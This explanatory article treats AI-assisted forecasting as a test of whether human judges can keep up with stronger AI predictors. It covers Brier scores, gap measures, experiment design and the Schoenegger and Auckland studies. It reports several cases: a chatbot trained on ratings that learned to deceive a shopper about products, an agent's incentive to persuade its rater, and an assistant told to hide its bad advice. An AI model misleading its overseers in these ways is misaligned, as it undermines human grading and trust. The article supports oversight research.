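# AI-assisted human forecasters as a test of closing the prediction gap

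## The prediction gap and how an assisted forecaster is scored

In AI-assisted forecasting, a person predicts an event with help from an AI system, usually a language model that answers questions in a chat window. This matters for AI oversight because people train and supervise AI systems partly by grading their actions, and a grade often depends on a forecast of what the action will lead to. Once the AI system makes these forecasts better than the grader does, the grader can no longer tell good actions from bad ones by predicting their consequences. The prediction gap measures this disadvantage as the difference in forecasting error between a weaker judge and a stronger predictor on the same questions. The judge is whoever must reach the final forecast or verdict, with or without help.

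Suppose the director of a city's bus service asks an AI system for a plan to shorten journeys. The system proposes moving forty stops and retiming the traffic lights on two main roads. The director has to grade the plan before anyone carries it out, so her grade depends on what she expects it to do. She expects passengers to be angry about the moved stops, so she gives the plan a low grade. The system, using far more traffic records than she could read, forecasts that journeys will be a tenth shorter and that the complaints will stop within a month. If that forecast is right, she has given a good plan a low grade, and she might have given a higher one to a bad plan that looked good. A system trained on her grades would learn to produce plans that look good to her, even when they are bad.

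In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) produced this failure in a simulated shop. They trained a chatbot with reinforcement learning from human feedback, the common method of adjusting a model towards answers that raters like, but used a larger language model in place of a human as both shopper and rater. The chatbot could see a full table of three products' features, which was hidden from the shopper. The shopper rated the chatbot straight after the conversation, when it could only predict how the purchase would turn out. As training went on, the ratings rose while the shopper's true benefit, computed from the hidden table, fell below zero. In one conversation, the trained chatbot claimed that two televisions had the 8K resolution the customer needed, when none of the three did.

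Poor foresight also leads people to reject good actions. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of move 37 in AlphaGo's second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol. Leading players thought the move was a blunder and understood its strength only after the game. The paper's training method rewards an agent according to an overseer's forecast of how useful each step will be, and keeps real outcomes out of that forecast, so the agent gains nothing from long schemes the overseer does not understand. But the agent also fails to learn excellent plans whose value the overseer cannot foresee. In the experiments, overseers with better foresight produced better agents, and the paper lists prediction markets and tournaments among the possible sources of such foresight.

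Liang and colleagues' remedy was to show raters a simulated outcome before asking for the rating. Another proposal still has the judge predict the outcome, but lets the judge consult a language model assistant. This assistant may or may not be the same system as the stronger predictor.

### Questions that reality answers later

Plans like the bus director's make a poor test of whether an assistant narrows the gap. If she rejects the plan, nobody finds out what it would have done, and if she accepts it, a single outcome is weak evidence of how good the forecast was. A question such as "Will the central bank cut its rate before March?" will have an answer by March whatever the forecaster predicts, and an experimenter can ask hundreds like it. Such questions are only a proxy for judging actions, since few of them are about what will happen if somebody takes a particular action.

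The events being forecast must also still be in the future when the forecasts are submitted. In *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models*, Lee, Yang and colleagues (2025) trace several inflated early reports of AI forecasting skill to questions about past events. Some of those events had happened before the end of the model's training data, so the model could recall the result. In other cases, a web search restricted to older pages still returned documents written after the event. Asking only about future events prevents both problems, for the model and for the person using it.

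Judgmental forecasting, in which people weigh evidence and give a probability, was an established field before language models entered it. Its standard method is the tournament. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) explains that tournaments are needed because a pundit who writes that something "might happen" may mean a probability of 10% or of 90%, and so can rarely be wrong. The psychologist Philip Tetlock had earlier gathered about 29,000 predictions from 284 experts and found that they struggled to beat even simple statistical models. From 2011 the research agency of the US intelligence community ran a tournament in which five research programmes forecast more than 200 questions, on subjects from oil prices to leadership changes in Zimbabwe. The winning programme, the Good Judgment Project, each year moved its most accurate 2% of forecasters into elite teams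 and called them superforecasters. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* reports that they stayed accurate across hundreds of questions two years in a row, whereas forecasters who had only been lucky would have become less accurate in the following season.

### The Brier score

That tournament used the Brier score, which remains the usual measure of error. The score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A forecaster who states 80% scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it does not. A score of 0 is perfect, 1 is the worst possible, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25. A forecaster's overall score is the average over many questions.

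Squaring gives the score a useful property. If an event truly has an 80% chance, a forecaster who states 80% can expect 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16. Stating 100% or 60% raises the expected score to 0.20, so honesty is the best policy. More generally, if the true chance is p and the forecast is f, the expected score is

p(1 − p) + (f − p)².

The first term is the uncertainty of the event itself, which skill can't reduce, and the second is the forecaster's own error. When two forecasters answer the same questions, the first term is identical for both and cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. The difference between their Brier scores therefore reflects only skill, provided there are enough questions for luck to average out. If they answer different questions, the difference may also arise because one set contains more uncertain events.

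ForecastBench, an ongoing benchmark that puts unresolved questions to AI systems and compares their forecasts with people's, converts Brier scores into an index on which 100 is perfect and a constant 50% answer scores 50. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, gives scores of 68.9 for the typical superforecaster, 68.8 for the best specialised AI systems and 62.8 for ordinary people. These correspond to Brier scores of roughly 0.097, 0.097 and 0.138. On these figures, the prediction gap is about 0.04 between an ordinary person and the best AI, and close to zero between a superforecaster and the best AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* acknowledges a weakness in this comparison. The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, and it adjusts statistically for the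 fact that the AI systems have since answered different questions.

### The share of the gap closed and the remaining gap

Scoring an assisted forecaster takes three averages over one set of questions. Unaided error is the average error of people without an assistant, assisted error is that of people with one, and AI-alone error is that of the model's own forecasts. Two measures follow from them:

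share of the gap closed = (unaided error − assisted error) ÷ (unaided error − AI-alone error)

remaining gap = assisted error − AI-alone error

The share resembles an earlier measure from research on training models. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) trained strong models on the faulty labels of weak ones and measured how much of the strong models' ability they could recover. Their "performance gap recovered" is 0 if the strong model does no better than its weak teacher and 1 if it does as well as a copy trained on correct labels. On language tasks, plain training typically recovered about half of the gap. The same arithmetic applies to forecasting, but the middle score is that of a person advised by a model rather than a model trained by a weaker supervisor.

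In this invented example, the two measures diverge when the AI improves. The people and questions are the same in both rows.

| Invented figures | Unaided error | AI-alone error | Assisted error | Improvement from assistance | Share closed | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier AI | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 62.5% | 0.03 |
| Better AI | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.13 | 0.07 | 58.3% | 0.05 |

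The better AI reduces people's error by 0.07, up from 0.05, so an experiment that compared only assisted with unaided people would show progress. But assisted people are now further behind the AI, because the AI's error fell by 0.04 and assisted people's error fell by only 0.02.

Assisted forecasters keep pace, in the sense that matters for oversight, only if the remaining gap does not grow as AI-alone error falls. The share of the prediction gap they close must therefore rise with every improvement in the AI. The remaining gap equals the unclosed share multiplied by the whole prediction gap, so if the share stays constant, the remaining gap grows as the whole gap widens. In the example, people who still closed 62.5% of the gap would reach an error of 0.125 and trail the AI by 0.045. To trail by no more than the original 0.03, they would need an error of 0.11, which means closing 75%.

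The share is also unreliable when the prediction gap is small. If unaided people score 0.20 and the AI scores 0.19, a change of 0.01 in assisted error, which could easily arise by chance, moves the share by a hundred percentage points. The share means almost nothing for superforecasters, who are about level with the best systems. The remaining gap is still easy to interpret in such cases, and a negative value means that the person and the model together have beaten the model alone.

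### The copying objection

A person who copies every forecast from the stronger predictor gets a perfect score on both measures, closing 100% of the gap and leaving a remaining gap of zero, because their error is the same as the predictor's. But they catch none of the predictor's mistakes. If the bus director had copied her forecast from the system that wrote the plan, her grade of the plan would have been the system's own grade of it.

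A forecaster who knows that the model is usually better, and who cannot tell when it is worse, should copy it, but the resulting accuracy is not evidence of oversight. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) formalizes this distinction. Its baseline is the better of two blind policies, always following the person or always following the AI. A pair must beat that baseline to show complementarity, which means that person and model together outdo either alone. The paper also separates how often a judge sides with the AI in a disagreement from how well the judge chooses when to do so. A copier sides with the AI every time, so the copier's record gives no evidence of an ability to choose.

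ForecastBench provides a real example, with a market price as the adviser. Half of its questions come from prediction platforms, where the price or crowd forecast serves as a probability, and the question set includes a price recorded ten days before forecasts are due. Dominus (2026) calculated in *The Copier Line* that a forecaster who submitted that price unchanged would score 70.93 on the index. ForecastBench's own baseline models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. Seeing the price closed about 85% of the gap between the models' original score and the price's own score, but the models would have done better by simply repeating the price. Of 527 entries, 442 scored significantly worse than the price, and none was demonstrably better after correction for the number of tests. The two that came closest to beating it were an AI system from the company Cassi and the superforecasters'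 median forecast.

### The arms of a full test

A full test needs five arms: unaided people, assisted people, the AI alone, the simple average of the unaided and AI forecasts, and people who receive planted bad advice.

A control group of unaided people, drawn at random from the same pool and given the same questions, shows whether the assisted participants would have scored just as well by themselves. The prediction gap can't be measured without this group either. The assisted group is needed because an accurate assistant doesn't necessarily make a person's judgments accurate. People may ignore good advice, misread it, or talk themselves out of following it.

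Testing the AI alone shows whether the person's involvement reduced accuracy, but experimenters often leave this arm out. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 1,955 measured effects from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. Only 171 of the effects came with a measurement of the AI alone, and in those the person and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone by 0.35 standard deviations. The gain over unaided people was also larger when the AI was better than the person, as one would expect if much of the gain came from people adopting its answers. The tasks range well beyond forecasting and the studies vary widely, so neither average predicts the result of a particular forecasting experiment. They do show that people can do much better with AI than without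 it and still make the AI's output worse.

Experiments on scalable oversight, the problem of supervising systems that may outperform their supervisors, have differed on whether assisted people do better than the model alone. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) had people question an unreliable chatbot on difficult tasks. These people did much better than either the chatbot alone or people working unaided, so the remaining gap was below zero. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes two later studies with a model that was already highly accurate, in fields where the participants were unlikely to know anything the model did not. The forms of assistance tested had no overall advantage over simply consulting the model. The difference makes sense if people add most where they have information the model lacks, and it is a reason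 to repeat the AI-alone arm with every new model instead of reusing an old result.

Beating both the unaided person and the AI would not prove that anyone had exercised judgement, because averaging two forecasts reduces error mechanically. On any question, the Brier score of the midpoint between two forecasts equals the average of their two scores minus a quarter of the squared distance between them. In the invented example, unaided people score 0.20 and the earlier AI scores 0.12, for an average of 0.16. If person and AI typically differ by 20 percentage points, the midpoint scores 0.01 lower (a quarter of 0.04), at 0.15, which is also the assisted people's score. Even if they had reasoned carefully with the assistant for an hour, they would have done no better than simple averaging. The experimenter can compute this averaging arm from the unaided and AI-alone forecasts, so it needs no extra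 data.

Only the arm with planted bad advice separates a forecaster who copies the assistant from one who checks its advice. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the assistant's sound forecasts have an error of 0.10. The copier's error is also 0.10, while the checker, who sometimes overrules good advice, has an error of 0.12. Now suppose the experimenter corrupts one forecast in ten, giving those forecasts an error of 0.60, and the checker keeps the error on them to 0.20. The copier's average error rises to 0.15 and the checker's to 0.128. The ordinary arms, in which the advice was always sound, would have wrongly favoured the copier.

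*A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* (2025) similarly treats the judge's accuracy as a naive measure of oversight. It proposes instead comparing the reward an AI earns by arguing for the true answer with the reward it earns by arguing for the false one. If the judge copies the AI's answer, the two rewards are equal, so the measure is zero however accurate the AI normally is. The comparison is also relevant to a danger in Farquhar and colleagues' method, where an agent still has an incentive to convince a human rater that its next action will turn out well.

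An arm with planted bad advice is hard to build in forecasting because the experimenter doesn't know the answers either, and so can't plant a forecast that is certain to be wrong. The experimenter can, however, spoil the assistant's reasoning. In an experiment with 991 people, Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024, *AI-Augmented Predictions*) instructed one assistant to be overconfident and to neglect base rates, the frequencies with which similar events have happened before. Some spoiled forecasts will be close to the truth by luck, and a person who follows them will appear to have judged well. The arm therefore needs many questions, along with the model's unspoiled forecast for each, so that the experimenter can measure how much worse the planted advice was.

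## The GPT-4 Turbo experiment with 991 forecasters

On 21 November 2023, Schoenegger and colleagues gave about a thousand people a chatbot to consult and asked them to forecast six numbers. One group's chatbot was instructed to forecast well, another's was instructed to forecast badly, and the third group had a weaker chatbot that was not supposed to forecast. The researchers wanted to know whether ordinary people forecast better after talking to a strong language model, and whether the quality of its advice mattered.

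The strong model was GPT-4 Turbo, now three years old, which OpenAI had released two weeks earlier. In an earlier tournament that the researchers cite, its predecessor GPT-4 did not do significantly better than answering 50% to every question. AI forecasting has improved a great deal since. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of the ten best bots finished 0.26 points per question behind ten professional forecasters, a difference that could easily be chance. The gains in the 2023 experiment therefore came from a much weaker model than people can use today.

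Schoenegger and colleagues posted their paper in February 2024 and revised it that August, with slightly different figures. The first version reported a 23% gain for both assistants. *From Prediction to Foresight* (2025) still quotes that number as an improvement in "human superforecasting accuracy", although the participants were ordinary members of an online panel.

### Participants, questions and assistants

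The researchers recruited 1,152 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They excluded 161 who failed an attention check or never used the chatbot, which left 991. Everyone earned $5, and three people drawn at random from the ten most accurate won another $100. The random draw gave people less reason to gamble on extreme answers than a prize for the single best forecaster would have.

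All six questions asked for a number that nobody could know until the end of December:

- the closing value of the Dow Jones Transportation Average, an index of US transport shares
- the number of refugees and migrants reaching Europe by sea across the Mediterranean that month
- the hash rate of the Bitcoin network, meaning the number of calculations its computers make each second, in trillions
- the number of commercial flights in operation worldwide on 31 December
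- the number of AI papers posted that month on a large preprint server
- the exchange rate of the US dollar against the Russian rouble

Participants could type in any number they liked. They gave no probabilities, so the Brier score does not apply.

The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of three chatbots, all with the same chat window. Participants had to send at least one message and could send more, up to an undisclosed limit of 25. GPT-4 Turbo had no internet access and its training data ended in April 2023, so it had no information about the seven months before the experiment.

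The "superforecasting" assistant was GPT-4 Turbo with a long hidden instruction to start from base rates, adjust for the particular case, weigh the evidence on both sides, and give a best estimate with a range around it. The instruction also listed ten rules of good forecasting from a book by Tetlock and Dan Gardner, such as breaking a hard problem into smaller ones.

The "noisy" assistant was the same model with the opposite instructions. It was told to take an extreme position, ignore base rates and contrary evidence, and admit no uncertainty. It was also told to hide this and persuade users that it was a superforecaster with an excellent record, so they received confident bad advice without warning.

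The control group used DaVinci-003, an older and much weaker OpenAI model instructed to be helpful but give no forecasts. The researchers preferred this to having no chatbot because people without one might have rushed through the questions, and any gain in the other groups could then have come from spending more time on the task. But the experiment therefore had no unaided forecasters, and the researchers acknowledge that their data can't rule out that people forecast worse with an assistant than with none, though they think this unlikely. The measured gains are larger than the true gain over working alone if the weak model distracted or misled the control group, and smaller if it helped them think.

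### The error measure

For each question, the error was the distance between a person's forecast and the true value. The questions used different units, such as roubles and refugees, so the errors couldn't be averaged directly. The researchers first trimmed the most extreme 5% of errors at each end. They then divided each error by the control group's standard deviation on that question, which measures how widely the group's errors varied, and capped the result at three. A person's score was their average over the six questions, and lower scores were better.

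The researchers had preregistered a plan to trim only the control group. They trimmed all three groups instead, because a few extreme answers had made the groups' average errors differ by up to a factor of a thousand on some questions. The change was sensible, and they disclosed it in the revised paper, but it shows how much the averages depend on how the analysis handles forecasters who were wrong by orders of magnitude.

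On the flights question, the control group's average error was 0.39, with a standard deviation of 1.00. Almost exactly these figures would result if 13% of the group had errors at the cap of three and everyone else had errors close to zero (0.13 × 3 = 0.39). The real errors surely varied more than that, but on a question like this the average depends mainly on how many people made very large errors.

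### Accuracy with each assistant

The average error was 0.89 in the control group, 0.68 among users of the superforecasting assistant (24% lower) and 0.64 among users of the noisy one (28% lower). Both reductions were statistically significant (p < 0.001), but the difference between the two assistants was not (p = 0.39).

This result contradicted the researchers' prediction that people would do better with the superforecasting assistant. That assistant was clearly the better forecaster, coming closer to the truth on all six questions when the researchers put them directly to both assistants. The noisy assistant's answers were between 13% and 471% too high.

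| Question | Superforecasting assistant's own forecast | Noisy assistant's own forecast | Error, control group | Error, superforecasting users | Error, noisy users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transport shares | 6% too low | 13% too high | 0.89 | 0.66 | 0.41 |
| Sea arrivals | 20% too high | 471% too high | 0.71 | 0.34 | 0.68 |
| Bitcoin hash rate | 49% too low | 57% too high | 1.99 | 2.10 | 1.47 |
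| Commercial flights | 4% too low | 46% too high | 0.39 | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| AI papers | 55% too low | 322% too high | 0.68 | 0.30 | 0.47 |
| Dollar in roubles | 15% too low | 70% too high | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.78 |

### The Bitcoin question

The noisy assistant's users did slightly better overall because of the question about Bitcoin's hash rate, where their error was 0.63 lower than that of the superforecasting assistant's users. The true answer was a very large number, and most other participants' forecasts were far too small. Schoenegger and colleagues suspect that many participants confused the hash rate with the dollar price of a bitcoin, a far smaller number. The noisy assistant had instructions to be extreme and pushed its users towards enormous numbers. Their typical forecast was about 100,000 times higher than in the other groups, and answers that could have been prices were at most half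 as common.

Without this question, the average errors are 0.67 for the control group, 0.40 with the superforecasting assistant and 0.47 with the noisy one. The gains over the control group become 41% and 29%, and users of the superforecasting assistant are now more accurate than users of the noisy one, as the researchers had predicted (p = 0.024 for the difference between the assistants). But the researchers decided on the exclusion after seeing the data, so they label it exploratory and say that the ranking of the two assistants needs replication.

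There is a reasonable case for leaving the question out. Forecasting the wrong quantity by mistake doesn't show poor judgement about the right one, and a score that favours any large number is a poor measure of judgement. But a good assistant should also clarify what a question means. If people used the superforecasting assistant and still confused the hash rate with the price, the assistant failed to help them, and the results should include that failure.

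The new ranking also depends largely on one question, about sea arrivals, where the noisy assistant made its worst forecast. If that question is dropped as well, the average error over the remaining four is 0.41 with the superforecasting assistant, 0.42 with the noisy one and 0.66 in the control group. Both assisted groups therefore have a lower error than the control group if either question or both are dropped, but the experiment does not establish which assistant was more useful.

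### Medians and the crowd

The researchers also worried that an assistant might steer everybody towards the same number, which would make combining their forecasts less effective at reducing error. To test for this, they calculated a median score for each question in each group and averaged these medians over the questions.

| Average of median scores | Control | Superforecasting users | Noisy users |
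|---|---|---|---|
| All six questions | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Without the Bitcoin question | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.28 |

The noisy group did best across all six questions but worst without the Bitcoin question, when its score was nearly twice the control group's (higher is worse). The researchers concluded that assistants do not consistently damage the wisdom of the crowd, but drew no firmer conclusion.

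The paper is not quite clear about what these medians measure. It presents them as scores for each group's median forecast, but the steps it describes seem to take the median of individual errors, which is a different quantity. If half of a crowd guesses 20% too high and the other half 20% too low, the typical person is off by 20% while the crowd's average is exactly right. If the figures are medians of individual errors, they measure the typical participant's accuracy, not the crowd's. On either reading, the noisy assistant made forecasts less accurate on the five remaining questions.

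The medians also help explain the Bitcoin result. The two rows of the table imply median scores on that question of 2.55 for the control group (6 × 0.55 − 5 × 0.15), 2.57 for the superforecasting group and 1.06 for the noisy group. The first two scores would be nearly identical if the typical forecasts in both groups were thousands of times too small, because the error would then almost equal the true value, whether a person typed 300 or 40,000. A score of about 2.6 would then be the true hash rate measured in control-group standard deviations.

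On that scale, the superforecasting assistant's own forecast, which was 49% too low, would have scored about 1.3. Its users averaged 2.10 on this question, much worse than if they had copied the number the assistant gave the researchers, and most of them did not end up with a tolerable forecast like the assistant's. Perhaps they never asked for a number, or the assistant gave them a different one, or they typed its answer in the wrong units.

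### Whether the advice or the conversation helped

Since people gained about as much from bad advice as from good, Schoenegger and colleagues argue that the accuracy of the advice can't fully explain the improvement. They suggest that the conversation itself helped. With either GPT-4 Turbo assistant, people could discuss a question at length and get numerical estimates and arguments for a forecast, which may have made them think harder and more quantitatively. If so, even an unreliable assistant could improve its user's judgment.

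But the results for individual questions suggest that the advice mattered more than the overall averages imply. If users benefited mainly from the conversation, their gain from the noisy assistant should not depend much on how wrong its forecasts were. On the three questions where its forecast was less than 60% off (transport shares, the hash rate and flights), its users' errors were lower than the control group's by 0.48, 0.52 and 0.36. On the three where it was further off, their errors were lower by 0.21 for AI papers and 0.03 for sea arrivals, and higher by 0.11 for the rouble. The first three questions account for about nine-tenths of the noisy group's total gain. Six questions can only give a hint, though, and the superforecasting assistant shows no such pattern. Its users gained most on AI papers, where its own forecast was furthest from the truth.

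Bad advice may also have helped for a simpler reason, which is that it kept people from making much larger mistakes. A person who has no idea how many commercial flights operate in a day might type five thousand or five million. A forecast that is 46% too high is poor by a forecaster's standards, but it would be much closer than either guess. The noisy assistant's users had an average error of only 0.03 on this question. If every one of them had copied a forecast 46% too high, that score would mean that one standard deviation in the control group was around fifteen times the true number of flights, so an error of 46% would barely affect the score.

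Plots in the paper's appendix support this reading. They show that most of the noisy group's advantage came from having fewer errors at the upper limit set by the trimming. The medians also support it, if they are medians of individual errors. With Bitcoin excluded, the noisy group had a lower average error than the control group (0.47 against 0.67) but a higher median (0.28 against 0.15). The noisy assistant seems to have helped people who had no idea of the answer while making the typical forecast worse. The 28% gain is therefore a poor guide to how such an assistant would affect someone who already knows roughly what the answer should be.

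Rough numbers can't explain all the results either. On the transport share and flight questions, people did better with the noisy assistant than with the superforecasting one, even though the noisy assistant's own forecasts were further off. One possible reason is that it was told to give a number with every forecast and never express doubt, so its users may have been more likely to come away with a definite figure. The superforecasting assistant gave ranges and arguments on both sides along with its estimates, which is better practice but makes it harder for users to pick a single number to submit.

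The chat logs could show how many final answers simply repeated a number from the conversation. In the first version of the paper, Schoenegger and colleagues say they looked at the logs and found participants both asking for forecasts and discussing the questions, but they give no counts. Participants gave no forecast before consulting the assistant, so the final answers alone can't show how far anyone moved towards its advice.

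The control group doesn't help separate the two explanations, because its model was both much weaker than the others' and told not to forecast. A survey of the field, *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), also notes that the experiment does not isolate the mechanism behind the gain. Two more groups would have isolated it, one in which GPT-4 Turbo discussed the questions but gave no forecasts, and one in which people saw its forecasts but could not talk to it.

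The experiment also had no group with plain GPT-4 Turbo, so it can't show whether the superforecasting instructions improved the assistant. Later evidence suggests they may have done little. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (2025) tested many ways of instructing models to forecast, including a prompt that drew on the same ten rules, and none produced a significant improvement after correcting for the number of tests. The difference between the two assistants' own forecasts may therefore be due more to harm from the noisy instructions than to any benefit from the superforecasting ones.

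### Skill and difficulty

Studies of consultants, programmers and call-centre staff had found that weaker workers gained most from language models, and Schoenegger and colleagues expected the same in forecasting. To measure skill before the main task, they asked participants to forecast whether three things would happen by the end of the year: US petrol rising above $4 a gallon, an earthquake of magnitude 5 or more anywhere in the world, and Mike Johnson ceasing to be Speaker of the House of Representatives. Participants also guessed the average answer that other participants would give. The researchers ranked participants by their combined accuracy on the forecasts and the guesses, and counted the top half as higher-skilled.

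The higher-skilled half gained about as much as the rest. The estimated difference in gain was 0.004 for the superforecasting assistant (p = 0.95) and 0.001 for the noisy one (p = 0.99). This is weak evidence that everybody benefits equally, because skill was measured with only three questions, which are very few for telling skilled forecasters from lucky ones. One of the three, about the earthquake, was also close to a certainty. Schoenegger and colleagues reported a significant link between the skill measure and accuracy in the first version (p = 0.025), but after a modest change in the data processing, the higher-skilled half no longer forecast significantly better on the main questions (p = 0.23). If the measure did not identify better forecasters, it could not show whether they gain less.

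The estimate is also imprecise. Its standard error was 0.06, so the data are compatible with skilled people gaining about 0.12 more or 0.12 less than others. A difference of that size would be more than half the average gain of 0.21. The result is better read as a failure to find a difference than as evidence that there is none.

The test of difficulty has a similar weakness. A random tenth of the control group, around thirty people, rated how hard each question was, and they rated the questions on the Bitcoin hash rate and sea arrivals hardest. With all six questions included, neither assistant's effect differed significantly between hard and easy questions. When the researchers left out the Bitcoin question, the noisy assistant was significantly less helpful on hard questions (p = 0.004). But that left only one hard question, on sea arrivals, for which the noisy assistant's forecast was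 471% too high. The result may therefore reflect that one extremely bad forecast rather than an effect of difficulty in general.

The experiment used only six questions, which weakens every comparison between the assistants. Its sample of 991 people gives narrow margins of error for how people in general would have answered those six questions, but not for how they would have answered six others. The Bitcoin question shows how much a single question can change the results.

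### A similar experiment in Auckland

There seems to be no direct replication. A later pilot, *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (2026), collected forecasts from people alone, people with a model, and models alone, but had only 26 teams of three.

The published figures from the GPT-4 Turbo experiment are not enough to calculate what share of the gap was closed. The tables give the assistants' own errors as percentages of the true value, but the users' errors in control-group standard deviations. Converting between the two requires the size of each standard deviation, which neither the tables nor the appendix gives. These sizes could be calculated from the participants' raw forecasts, but the control group would still have to be used as a substitute for unaided people.

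An experiment from the same autumn measured all three errors on one scale. Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024), in *Can large language models help predict results from a complex behavioural science study*, asked people at the University of Auckland to predict the size of 24 effects from a large psychology study. The study had measured how people's opinions of a man or a woman change when that person shows anger at work. The researchers already knew the results but nobody had published them, so neither the participants nor the model could look them up.

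Each participant first made all 24 predictions without help. Then 116 of them could consult a chatbot running on GPT-4 and revise their predictions, while another 107 could search the internet but not use AI. The researchers also had GPT-4 do the task alone 50 times. They measured error as the squared difference between the predicted and the true effect, averaged over the 24 effects.

In the chatbot group, the median error fell from 0.27 to 0.23, a statistically significant improvement. GPT-4 alone had a median error of 0.09, so a participant who copied a typical GPT-4 answer would have cut their error by two-thirds. People with the chatbot closed about 22% of the gap between their own first predictions and the model's, leaving a gap of 0.14. Using means instead of medians, the share is 23%.

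Some of this modest gain may have come from having a second try. In the internet group, the median error fell from 0.30 to 0.28. That fall was not significant, but neither was the difference between the two groups' improvements (p = 0.11). The 24 effects also cover only six traits, such as competence and warmth, each tested with every combination of male or female target and male or female rater. Gender turned out to matter little, so as a test of forecasting, this is closer to six questions than to 24.

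Lippert and colleagues also averaged the predictions within each group. Before participants in the chatbot group consulted the chatbot, their averaged predictions already had a correlation of 0.92 with the true effects, slightly higher than the 0.89 of GPT-4's own averaged predictions. Collectively, they could already tell which effects would be large and which small. After the conversations the correlation was still 0.92, but the error of the averaged predictions had fallen from 0.13 to 0.08. This suggests that the chatbot mainly corrected the scale of the group's predictions. A confused forecaster could get much the same help from a rough figure for the world's commercial flights, even one that was 46% too high.

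## How people weigh an AI's forecast against their own

When an experiment records people's forecasts before and after they consult an assistant, as the Auckland one did, researchers can measure how far the advice moved each person. Psychologists call this arrangement a judge-advisor system. The judge makes a first forecast alone, sees the advice, and then submits a final forecast, which may be the same as the first.

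### Weight of advice

The weight of advice is the fraction of the distance from the first forecast to the advice that the final forecast covers:

weight of advice = (final forecast − first forecast) ÷ (advice − first forecast)

Suppose the bus director thinks there is a 30% chance that complaints about the moved stops will end within a month. Her AI assistant puts the chance at 70%, and she settles on 40%. She has moved 10 of the 40 percentage points between her forecast and the assistant's, so her weight of advice is 0.25. It would be 0 if she had stayed at 30%, 0.5 if she had gone to the midpoint, and 1 if she had copied the assistant.

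The measure is common enough that *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* pooled 129 independent samples, but it becomes unreliable when the advice is close to the first forecast. Suppose the director's first forecast is 30%. If the assistant's figure is 32% and she ends at 35%, her weight of advice is 2.5. If the figure is 31% and she ends at 25%, the weight is −5. She may have made these small revisions only because she remembered something about last year's complaints, yet a handful of such values can distort an average over hundreds of forecasts. If the assistant's figure is also exactly 30%, the weight is undefined because the calculation divides by zero, even though learning that the assistant agrees may be useful to her.

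Liu and Sinchaisri (2026), in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, handle these cases in a typical way. They drop forecasts within five units of the advice, on a scale that runs to 1,000, and set values above 1 to 1 and values below 0 to 0. As a result, a person who moves past the advice, perhaps because the assistant's reasons seem to justify an even bolder forecast, looks like someone who copied it, and a person who moves away from the advice looks like someone who ignored it.

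### What a weight does to accuracy

Call the person's first forecast h, the AI's forecast a and the weight of advice w, so that the final forecast is (1 − w)h + wa. Assume that neither forecaster is too high or too low on average, and that their errors have typical sizes s_h and s_a (standard deviations). The correlation r between the errors is 1 if the two always miss in the same direction and in proportion, and 0 if their misses are unrelated. The error of the final forecast is the same weighted average of the two errors. Squaring it and averaging over many questions gives the mean squared error:

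(1 − w)²s_h² + w²s_a² + 2w(1 − w)r s_h s_a

For probability forecasts, these errors are distances from the true chance. The weight that makes the expression smallest is

best weight = (s_h² − r s_h s_a) ÷ (s_h² + s_a² − 2r s_h s_a).

Take a person whose typical error is 1, an AI whose typical error is 0.5, and a correlation of 0.3.

| Weight of advice | What the person does | Mean squared error |
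|---|---|---|
| 0 | Ignores the AI | 1.00 |
| 0.4 | Moves less than halfway | 0.47 |
| 0.5 | Takes the midpoint | 0.39 |
| 0.89 | Uses the best weight | 0.24 |
| 1 | Copies the AI | 0.25 |

Giving the AI's forecast a weight of 0.4 cuts the person's error by more than half and closes 70% of the prediction gap, but copying the AI would have cut the remaining error almost in half. Only weights between about 0.79 and 1 beat copying, and the best of them improves on it by just 0.01.

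A person's own forecast should get positive weight only if the best weight on the AI's forecast is below 1, which happens when r is smaller than s_a ÷ s_h. In the example that ratio is 0.5 and r is 0.3, so the person has a little to add. If a forecaster's every error were the AI's error plus some unrelated noise of her own, r would equal s_a ÷ s_h, the best weight would be 1, and her forecast would add no information to the AI's. If r is higher still, the best forecast lies past the AI's, in the direction away from the person's own. With r at 0.7, for instance, the best weight is 1.18. The limit on r also falls as the AI improves. A person who kept to a weight of 0.4 would still have an error of 0.36 if the AI became perfect.

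The formula also implies that the best weight on the AI's forecast is below one half only if the AI is less accurate than the person, whatever the correlation. If an experiment reports an average weight of 0.4 on advice from a better forecaster, that weight is therefore too low.

### Measured weights

In Liu and Sinchaisri's experiment, 69 people on a university course played city managers in a game and forecast quantities such as the number of applications to a grant programme. They received advice labelled as coming from the city's own AI system, a personal AI assistant or a human expert, although the researchers had fixed every number beforehand. The average weight of advice was 0.38 for the city's AI, 0.41 for the personal AI and 0.44 for the human expert. These differences were not statistically significant, and each source came with different tasks in a fixed order, so they don't show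 that people prefer human advice. In an earlier experiment, *Humans rely more on algorithms than social influence*, people instead gave an algorithm's advice about 0.11 more weight than a crowd's, and the difference grew as the problems became harder.

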